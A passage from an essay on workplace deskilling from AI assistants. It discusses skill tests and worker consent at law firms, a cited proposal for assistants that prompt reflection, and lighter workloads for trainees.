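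Tests also give workers the information they need to consent to losing a skill. A firm could show a junior lawyer her unassisted scores every six months and let her choose between more drafting and more work with the model. Her choice would be meaningful only if choosing drafting didn't hurt her chances of promotion. Such consent answers most of the complaints about mastery and bargaining, particularly if the firm shares what it saves. But the client still needs a competent reviewer, and she can't consent on his behalf.

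Tool makers could also help. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, propose assistants that prompt users to reflect and sometimes encourage them to stop using the assistant. They expect companies to have little financial reason to build these, particularly ones that reduce use, so they also call for public information campaigns and regulation. They searched about 18,000 papers from the main AI conferences of 2025 and found none on deskilling.

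Prompts to reflect would suit someone who wants to keep her skill but forgets to practise. A trainee with thirty memos due by Friday would click past them, so her firm would have to give her fewer memos instead.
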